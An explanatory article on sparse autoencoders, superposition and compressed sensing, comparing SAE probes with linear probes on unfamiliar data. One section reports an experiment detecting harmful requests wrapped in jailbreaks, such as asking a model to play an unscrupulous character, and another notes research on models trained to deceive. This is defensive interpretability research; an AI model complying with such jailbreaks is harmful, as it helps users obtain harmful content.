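# Why sparse autoencoders can fail on out-of-distribution tasks: concepts that are linearly represented but not linearly accessible

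## What are superposition, sparse autoencoders and distribution shift?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It is meant to split those numbers into parts that a person can recognise, such as "the text is in French" or "this is a legal citation". SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone. How reliable the parts are on unfamiliar text depends on how the larger network stores concepts.

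### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). This list is called the activation, written y. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in interpretability research, and about 4,096 in many larger models. Individual entries are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things.

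According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaning lies in directions rather than in single entries. Each concept i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

y ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … = Wz

Here z lists the concept values, with zero for an absent concept, and the columns of the matrix W are the concepts' directions. Only the step from concepts to activation is linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the concepts themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input.

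In a layer with two dimensions, the concept "French" might have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "legal text" the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A passage with French at strength 2 and legal text at strength 1 then produces the activation 2·(0.8, 0.6) + 1·(−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2). Each entry depends on both concepts, so neither entry corresponds to a single concept. But because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the activation by each direction entry by entry and summing the results (the dot product) gives exactly 2 and 1.

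The evidence for the hypothesis is good but not uniform. The best-known case is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in an image network, whose activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activations for the two objects pictured separately. Across ten further examples, the sums matched better than a baseline when computed on the network's activations, but not when computed on raw pixels. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, which a single direction with a single strength cannot capture. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret those circles.

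The hypothesis is often taken to include a second claim, that the next layer can pick out a concept in one step. Elhage and colleagues count this as a benefit of linear representations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storage and access as separate assumptions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues do the same in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), and complain that researchers routinely conflate the two. The difference doesn't matter in the two-concept example, but it begins to matter when a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

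### Superposition

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a 512-dimensional layer has room for 512. A language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. When a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, and reading one concept picks up traces of others.

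Shi and colleagues work through an arrangement that shows both the benefit and the drawback of superposition. Three concepts lie in a plane, 120° apart: French at (1, 0), legal text at (−0.5, 0.87) and "mentions a dog" at (−0.5, −0.87). If only French is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the exact strengths of all three concepts from only two dimensions.

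If French has strength 1 and legal text has strength 0.4, the activation is (0.8, 0.35) and the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. Setting the negative values to zero gives strengths of 0.8 for French and 0 for legal text, so French is underestimated and legal text is missed. If all three concepts have strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a passage with none of them, so no method could tell those two passages apart from the activation alone.

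Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together, which means that z must be sparse. Suppose that each of the three concepts is present in 5% of passages, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 0.7% of passages, so superposition causes almost no error. If each concept is instead present in half of all passages, two or more occur together in half of all passages.

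Small networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of when a sparse list can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries.

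The evidence for superposition in real language models is more indirect, because nobody has a list of the true concepts to count against the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues discuss a probing study of the Pythia models in which single neurons respond to many unrelated word sequences, while a sum of three neurons picks out one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the models have more features than neurons.

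### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a concept in an activation. A researcher collects activations labeled French or not French and fits a weight vector a and an offset a₀, usually by logistic regression. The probe classifies an activation y as French when a·y + a₀ is positive.

If y = Wz, the score a·y is the sum of all the concepts' values, each weighted by the overlap between its concept's direction and a. The term for the concept being probed is the signal, and the other terms are cross-talk. In the three-concept example, a probe that points along the French direction computes z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃. Training may tilt the probe to reduce the cross-talk common in the training data, but no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both of the other concepts' directions, so some cross-talk always remains.

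A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties linearly readable. Probes are also limited to properties that someone has labelled.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs no labels. It consists of two maps, an encoder that turns an activation into a code h and a decoder that turns the code back into an approximate activation ŷ:

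h = σ(Ey + b)

ŷ = Dh + c

The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c are learned, and σ is a simple non-linear rule. The columns of D are the atoms, the SAE's candidates for concept directions, and D as a whole is the dictionary. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, observe that the decoder contains both hypotheses at once: it is linear, and it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimise, on average over many activations,

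‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·S(h)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. S(h) is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the code uses more atoms or uses them more strongly. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction loss.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply this method to language models. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the code (the L1 norm) and fixed every atom's length at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Their atoms scored higher than single neurons and the directions from older decompositions on an automated test of how well a short description predicts activation, though the advantage faded in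 later layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, later scaled up the method, training an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations of GPT-4.

SAE designs differ mostly in the rule σ. The table applies the three common rules to the same five encoder values, (3.0, 0.4, −1.2, 1.1, 0.7).

| Encoder | Rule | Resulting code | What controls sparsity |
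|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Negative values become zero | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 1.1, 0.7) | L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values |
| JumpReLU | Values below a learned threshold (here 0.5) become zero | (3.0, 0, 0, 1.1, 0.7) | L0 penalty, the number of non-zero entries |
| Top-K | All but the K largest values (here K = 2) become zero | (3.0, 0, 0, 1.1, 0) | The choice of K, with no penalty |

The L1 penalty that usually accompanies ReLU grows with the strength of active entries as well as their number, so training pushes every active entry below its proper value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to separate whether an atom is active from how strongly it is active. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged. Top-K avoids the penalty altogether, but it uses the same number of atoms for a simple sentence as for a complex one. In the *Jumping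 Ahead* experiments on activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as faithfully as Top-K at equal sparsity.

An SAE can reconstruct activations faithfully without learning the right atoms. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited atoms but only one is active at a time. It could copy every activation perfectly by keeping an atom for each, but it would reveal no structure. Milder versions of this problem appear in experiments where the true features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 true features, in which a Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20 but only 23.4% with K set to 50.

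### The sparse coding problem

Behind the encoder stands an older problem. Given a dictionary D and an activation y, which few atoms make up that activation, and in what amounts? Sparse coding poses it as a minimisation:

h*(y) = argmin over h of ½‖y − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, again the L1 norm, encourages a sparse code. Unlike in SAE training, the dictionary is fixed, and the only unknown is the code of one activation.

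In the three-concept example, the passage with French at 1 and legal text at 0.4 shows what the second term does. Equal amounts of all three directions cancel, so every code of the form (1 + s, 0.4 + s, s) reconstructs the activation (0.8, 0.35) perfectly. If entries cannot be negative, as in a ReLU encoder, the code with the smallest sum is the true one, (1, 0.4, 0). The minimisation finds this code, apart from a slight shrinkage that disappears as λ approaches zero, and so recovers the legal concept that the dot products missed.

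Solving the problem properly takes an iterative algorithm that starts afresh for every activation. An SAE encoder approximates the solution in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and the rule σ. This is called amortised inference, because the SAE learns how to find codes once, in training, and reuses the same encoder for all later inputs.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

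A function learned from examples is only sure to work on data like those examples. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, with the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, and the change is called a distribution shift. An SAE is trained on activations, while a classifier that uses its codes is trained on a separate set of labelled examples. A French product review may therefore be in-distribution for an SAE trained on general web text but out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on English reviews.

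Most shifts that people worry about in practice are changes of domain, language or style, such as from news to medical notes, English to French, or edited prose to chat messages. These shifts can introduce concepts that were rare or absent in training. In terms of y = Wz, entries of z that were nearly always zero in training are then often nonzero, and a learned dictionary may have no atom for them.

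Compositional shift is narrower, because every concept is familiar and only the combinations are new. Barin-Pacela and colleagues define it by the support of z, the set of concepts active together. In their smallest example, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. With the concepts used above, the training set would contain French legal texts and legal texts about dogs, and the test set would contain French texts about dogs. The directions in W stay the same. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the design to Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which most training pictures show water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. Real shifts usually mix the two kinds. For example, moving from English to French reviews introduces new vocabulary and also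 puts familiar opinions into a new language. The compositional case is still worth isolating because a failure there cannot be explained by a concept missing from the training data.

An SAE ought to do well in this case. If its code matched the true concepts up to order and scale, a classifier for French text would need only one entry of the code, and that entry would be the same whether the text was about law or dogs. A score computed from the raw activation can change with the topic, because it includes cross-talk from the other concepts present. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that representations with a separate coordinate for each concept should, in principle, carry over better to new data. SAEs were built to produce such representations by undoing superposition, but plain linear probes on the raw activations do better in the comparisons on unfamiliar data that the paper cites.

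## How do sparse autoencoders compare with linear probes on unfamiliar data?

Researchers compare the two methods by training two classifiers on the same labelled examples. One is a linear probe on the raw activation, often called a dense probe because it can use every entry. The other is an SAE probe, which uses only the SAE's code, and usually only a few entries of it. Researchers often pick the k atoms whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then fit a logistic regression to those k strengths. They then test both classifiers on data that differ from the training data in some known way.

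On familiar data, the dense probe should be more accurate than a probe on the SAE code, because the code leaves out part of the activation. The argument for SAEs is that they should help on unfamiliar data. A probe limited to an atom for French, for example, should ignore coincidental patterns in the training set, such as the French texts being longer than the English ones.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

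In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on prompts in which a user asks a chat model for something harmful. Some prompts contained a jailbreak, extra text meant to make the model comply, such as an instruction to play an unscrupulous character. They labeled a prompt harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

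The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them innocuous, such as asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous wrappings. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training, which made the test harder.

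Dense probes were nearly perfect on both the familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the single best atom couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 atoms, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new examples from the same sources, but they were clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had expected the opposite.

Two follow-up experiments help explain the failure. The original SAEs were trained on general text, and training them further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction ŷ instead of the activation y also did worse on the out-of-distribution set, even though they could use every entry of ŷ. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct must therefore have carried useful information about harmful intent.

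Cleaning the data before the comparison favoured the dense probes. By inspecting SAE atoms, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it removed this and other accidental differences. Otherwise, the dense probes might have relied on them and generalised less well.

### A wider range of tasks

Harmful intent may not be representative of other concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. Its main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. It scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

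Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher who already has good tools gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They chose the one with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. The difference between the two test scores is the benefit of having SAEs. Choosing on validation data matters because anyone who tries many SAEs and keeps the best test score will find some apparent wins by luck.

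With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, and they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAEs a meaningful average advantage. They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no meaningful average advantage.

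The distribution-shift tests covered eight tasks, each with 300 altered test examples. Three tasks changed the language of the prompts. Three asked about historical figures and either changed how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters. Two used harder published versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Validation data from the original distribution are a poor guide to performance on shifted data, so the researchers again compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, which generalised better overall.

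One language task, detecting the phrase "living room", illustrates such a failure. An atom detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the atom responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The atom was closer to a detector of the English expression than of the concept of a living room.

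Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant atoms caused the drop in performance. On three of the shifted tasks, they started with eight atoms, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on the third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. In the living-room task, all eight atoms scored between 0.45 and 0.65 in French, so choosing different ones among them could not have helped much. The highest-scoring atom was described as responding to laboratory equipment, which suggests that even these weak scores partly reflect accidents of the test set.

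Some favourable results for SAE probes depend on what they are compared with. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting questions about biological weapons. Their probes used each atom's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When the latter group tried Bricken's approach on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole prompt too, by learning how much weight to give each token, and the SAE share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in the project and call their results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

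Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024. Probing performance trended slightly upward with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Two papers find a similar deficit in image models without any shift. *SwordBench* (2026) compared several linear classifiers with non-linear ones on photographs of faces and images of skin lesions. Linear classifiers on the raw representation did about as well as the non-linear ones, but logistic regression on SAE codes did significantly worse. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on a small image benchmark, compared with 0.897 for the best combinations of atoms from a Top-K SAE and 0.752 for those from a ReLU SAE. These scores come from the data used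 for fitting, and the linear classifier had more supervision, so the size of the gap means little. But both papers suggest that SAE probes already do worse than linear probes on familiar data, and that this accounts for some of their deficit under shift.

### Linear probes can fail too

The dense probe was nearly perfect on jailbreaks, but it does less well on some other concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information given or from what the model knows. They trained probes for a chat version of Gemma 2 on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On other SQuAD examples, the dense probe at layer 31 was right about 90% of the time and the best single atom about 80%.

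They then tested both on four other kinds of question:

| Test data | What makes a question unanswerable | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK, questions in the style of SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | A few atoms matched the dense probe |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | The passage belongs to a different question | Atoms did badly |
| Equations | A variable has no given value | Several atoms and the dense probe did well |
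| Celebrities | The person named is not famous | A few atoms did well, the dense probe did badly |

No method was reliable across all four datasets. Heindrich and colleagues also varied the set-up and found that the results were sensitive to it. Performance was generally worse at layer 20. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make all the results considerably worse, even though the task was nominally the same. Combining several atoms improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single atom.

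At layer 20, the SAE contained atoms that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but they were not the atoms that stood out on SQuAD, so a researcher with only SQuAD labels would have had no way to find them. This differs from the living-room case, where none of the eight selected atoms worked well in French. Searching the target datasets for good atoms is more lenient than a real test of generalisation, because some of the 131,000 atoms may fit any one dataset by chance.

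A linear probe's robustness also depends on how it is trained. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. It found little difference in robustness between most probe designs, except that linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on the training procedure. The paper did not compare them with SAEs, but its results are a reason not to treat linear probes as a fixed standard.

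### SAEs trained on a single domain

Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on broad collections of text, and a fixed number of atoms has to cover all of it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that training so broadly is a mistake. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B activations from about 195,000 medical exam and research questions (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Gemma Scope's SAEs.

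The medical SAEs accounted for 15–20% more of the variance in the activations, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions damaged the language model's predictions less. A linear map from the activations predicted their reconstruction errors less well, which suggests that they missed fewer linear concepts. Some of their atoms responded to specific medical topics, such as infectious mononucleosis or hair cells in the ear. O'Neill and colleagues' examples from Gemma Scope are more generic, and include atoms for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

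These results are encouraging for medical text, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar data because the study has no linear-probe baseline and no test on a shifted distribution. The medical SAE was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so the comparison mainly shows that an SAE does worse on text far from its training data. This is consistent with the partial improvement that Smith and colleagues saw after training on chat data. A medical SAE might well do worse than a general one on legal text, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test that.

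### The dispute over research priorities

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on SAEs. In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the moment. It would instead study topics such as how two versions of a model differ internally, and models that researchers have trained to deceive. They suspected the field as a whole had over-invested in SAEs.

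The team still recommended SAEs for exploring data and debugging odd behaviour. They said the jailbreak result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge from models and steering their outputs, and the team thought a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then.

In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE, with one atom for every human-understandable concept, might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, that is disappointing for interpretability in general, not specifically for SAEs.

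Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been content with SAE probes that came close to dense ones. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that the model had no single concept of harmful intent. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. In the post, the team concedes part of Marks's point, writing that they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But Marks's objection cannot explain the loss with reconstructions, because both probes in that comparison were dense and neither was restricted to a few concepts.

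Others thought the task was a poor fit for SAEs. Tom McGrath argued that unsupervised methods are appealing because they can find something new, whereas a probe can only look for a concept that someone has already labelled. Nanda agreed that this use was still promising, but said the original hopes had been much higher and included breaking activations down completely into clear concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's representation of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that captured the model's representation would score worse as a classifier, but might better predict whether the model will refuse a request.

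Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which people read the descriptions of the atoms and decide which ones the classifier may use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is similar but uses a language model instead of people. It produced small gains on two of three tasks, which is limited support for the idea.

### Were the shifts compositional?

Barin-Pacela et al. cite studies by Kantamneni et al. and Heindrich et al. as evidence that SAEs are not robust on unfamiliar data. But Barin-Pacela et al.'s explanation concerns compositional shift, in which concepts appear in new combinations, and none of the language-model studies above tested new combinations separately from other changes.

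| Study | What changed at test time | Compositional? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Jailbreaks, innocuous wrappings and sources of prompts | Partly: harmful intent in new settings, but with new material as well |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, translated tasks | Language | Possibly, if the model stores topic and language separately |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, other shifted tasks | Names, characters, or the difficulty of the examples | Mixed and uncontrolled |
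| Heindrich and colleagues | Type of question and subject matter | Mostly a change of domain |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no shifted test | No |

The translated tasks show why the label is hard to apply to real models. If Gemma has one concept for living rooms and another for French, then a French sentence about a living room is a new combination for a probe trained on English sentences, and the atom does not activate because the SAE fails to detect a familiar concept in a new combination. But the atom may represent only the English phrase, in which case the SAE either never had an atom for the general concept or had one that the selection missed. The AUC of 0.64 is compatible with both explanations.

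The dense probe performed almost as well when the jailbreaks changed, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect compositional shift to hurt linear probes as well as SAEs, because new combinations of concepts bring new cross-talk. Perhaps the direction for harmful intent overlaps little with those of the concepts in the new jailbreaks, or perhaps the new prompts did not change the mix of concepts very much. The dense probe's failure on celebrities seems to fit the theory better, but it would also occur if the model represented "I don't know this person" and "the passage doesn't say" as two different concepts.

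## Why can a concept be stored linearly and still be out of reach of a linear readout?

A network stores a concept when it computes an activation, and a probe or later layer reads the concept by computing a function of that activation. The linear representation hypothesis describes only how concepts are stored. Whether a linear function can read a concept depends on how many concepts share the layer and how many of them are active at once.

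### Two definitions

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng define the two operations separately. A concept is any function zᵢ that assigns a number to a text, such as 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it isn't. A layer with d dimensions has a linear representation of m concepts if y = Wz holds for every text, where W has one column for each concept. The concepts are linearly accessible if there are also probe vectors a₁, …, aₘ such that, for every concept i and every text in some chosen set,

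|aᵢ·y − zᵢ| < ε

ε is the largest tolerated error. Linear representation restricts how the network builds the activation, while linear accessibility requires that one fixed probe can read the concept from it with error below ε on every text in the set, not just on average.

Garg and colleagues quote Elhage and colleagues' claim that the next layer can pick out a linearly represented concept in one step, as an example of earlier work that treats linear representation and linear accessibility as equivalent. This is only partly fair, because Elhage and colleagues also warn at the outset that superposition causes interference that "requires nonlinear filtering", and they point to compressed sensing as the relevant mathematics. Their one-step argument is sound for a layer without superposition.

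A probe's score is the signal (aᵢ·wᵢ)zᵢ plus cross-talk of (aᵢ·wⱼ)zⱼ from each other concept j, so accessibility requires aᵢ·wᵢ to be close to 1 and the total cross-talk to be close to 0. The concepts' directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose French has the direction (1, 0) and legal text has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which overlap a good deal. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 on the French direction and 0 on the legal one, and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so both concepts can be read perfectly.

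Garg and colleagues go much further, constructing an arrangement in which all the concept directions nearly coincide, all the probe vectors nearly coincide, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own concept's direction, yet every concept remains readable. They do this by adding one long vector to every concept's direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe must point almost along its concept's direction. The construction bears on a common puzzle about SAEs, whose encoder and decoder weights for the same atom often differ. The encoder weights are used for reading and the decoder weights for writing, so neither set has to be the "true" direction.

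Linear readouts cannot recover every concept exactly when there are more concepts (m) than dimensions (d). The overlaps aᵢ·wⱼ form an m × m matrix. If every readout were perfect, this matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank would be m. But each overlap is a dot product of vectors with d entries, so the rank is at most d. Some cross-talk must therefore remain when m is larger than d.

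### Two concepts in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, a layer with a single dimension that stores French as +1 and legal text as −1. Its activation is y = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ is 1 if the text is French, z₂ is 1 if it is legal, and each is 0 otherwise. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other. The activation is 1 for a French text that isn't legal, −1 for a legal text that isn't French, and 0 for a text that is both or neither.

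A ReLU decoder reads French as y with negative values set to zero, and legal text as −y with negative values set to zero. It is right in every case except when both concepts are present, where it reports neither. That happens with probability p². A standard score for such a decoder is R², the share of a concept's variance that the decoder accounts for. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always guesses the average scores 0. Each concept has variance p(1 − p), so the ReLU decoder scores

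R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.75 if each concept is present in 20% of texts, about 0.95 at 5% and 0.99 at 1%.

The best linear decoder for French is p + y/2. At p = 0.05 it returns 0.55 for a French text, 0.05 for a text with neither concept and −0.45 for a legal text, when the right answers are 1, 0 and 0. A coefficient larger than 1/2 would improve the answer for French texts and worsen it for legal ones. Half of the variance in y comes from legal text, which is noise when decoding French, so R² is exactly 1/2 however rare the concepts are.

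Shi and colleagues say such concepts are in non-linear superposition, a term they take from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Concepts are in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover them to the desired accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Training can produce either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* compared small autoencoders with and without a ReLU on synthetic data whose concepts were correlated, for example because they lay along a figure of eight. With two or three hidden dimensions, both kinds of network learned similar patterns of overlap. With larger hidden layers, such as eight dimensions, the patterns diverged because the ReLU networks began to use non-linear superposition.

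The limit of 1/2 applies to estimating a concept's value, but most linear probes are classifiers, which only detect whether the concept is present. A probe that detects French whenever y is above 0.5 is right in exactly the same cases as the ReLU decoder, because the threshold does the same filtering as the ReLU. A low R² for a linear readout therefore doesn't show that a linear classifier will do badly, let alone that the concept is missing from the activation.

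Training can favor a code that no linear function can invert because that code gives a lower error when concepts are rare. If French and legal text share a dimension, the total expected squared error with a ReLU decoder is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to French and always reporting legal text as absent produces an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the comparison to a layer in which each stored concept already has its own perpendicular direction. Adding a concept opposite an existing one reduces the error in proportion to the probability that the new concept is present, and increases it in proportion to the probability that both are present. If the concepts are rare and independent, the increase is far smaller than the reduction, so a layer without superposition is never the best arrangement.

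Shi and colleagues also generalize the limit for linear decoders. If concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout of m concepts from d dimensions accounts for at most d/m of their variance on average. This limit is 1/2 for two concepts in one dimension and about 0.4% for a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions.

### Compressed sensing

Non-linear decoders can do much better because they can use the fact that z is sparse. Compressed sensing explains when this works.

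With more concepts than dimensions, the null space of W always contains non-zero vectors n, for which Wn = 0. Adding one of these vectors to a code changes the code but not the activation. Infinitely many codes fit any given activation, and no decoder of any kind can determine which one produced it without further information. In the one-dimensional example, the null space consists of equal amounts of French and legal text. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it has at least 995,904 dimensions.

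Sparsity supplies that information. Suppose at most k concepts are active at once. If two different k-sparse codes produced the same activation, their difference would be a non-zero vector in the null space with at most 2k non-zero entries, up to k from each code. If the null space contains no such vector, each activation has at most one k-sparse code.

The one-dimensional example fails this test even for k = 1, because the vector (1, 1) is in its null space and has only two non-zero entries. A French value of 1 alone produces the same activation as a legal value of −1 alone. The ReLU decoder worked only because values couldn't be negative, and the general theory doesn't include this restriction.

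The usual way to guarantee uniqueness is the restricted isometry property. A matrix W has this property at order 2k if there is a constant δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. In words, W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. It cannot shrink a non-zero one to nothing, so two k-sparse codes can never collide. Codes that differ substantially also give activations that differ substantially, and this keeps recovery stable when the activation contains a little noise.

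When δ is small enough, the unique sparse code is also the one with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce y exactly. Finding it this way, called basis pursuit, is much easier than trying every support, since there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active concepts from a million. Basis pursuit is the noise-free form of the sparse coding problem that SAE encoders approximate. It is not a linear function of y, because which concepts it selects depends on y.

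A random matrix has the property with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches

d ≥ C·k·log(m/k)

for some constant C, with natural logarithms here and below. The expression k·log(m/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible supports, so the requirement grows in line with the information needed to name the active concepts. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the dimensions needed, whereas doubling the total number of concepts adds only a little.

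Applying this to a language model takes two further assumptions. The decoder has to know W, which in practice has to be learned from data. W also has to have the restricted isometry property. Random directions give it this property, but learned ones may not, since related concepts often end up with similar directions. Checking whether a large matrix leaves all 2k-sparse vectors distinguishable from zero is usually intractable, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the overlap between every pair of directions is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. According to Shi and colleagues, a guarantee based on pairwise overlaps covers only about as many active concepts as the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 64 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

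### The price of reading linearly

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if the readout must be linear. The concept values z lie between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are non-zero. A single set of probes must recover every concept to within ε for every such z. The concept directions and the probes can be chosen together to minimise the number of dimensions, so no network could meet this requirement with fewer.

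On the order of k²·log(m)/ε² dimensions are provably enough. The proof gives each concept a random direction with entries of +1/√d and −1/√d, and uses that same direction as the concept's probe. Two such directions usually overlap only slightly, and with enough dimensions all pairs overlap by less than ε/k. At most k concepts contribute to the error, each by less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε.

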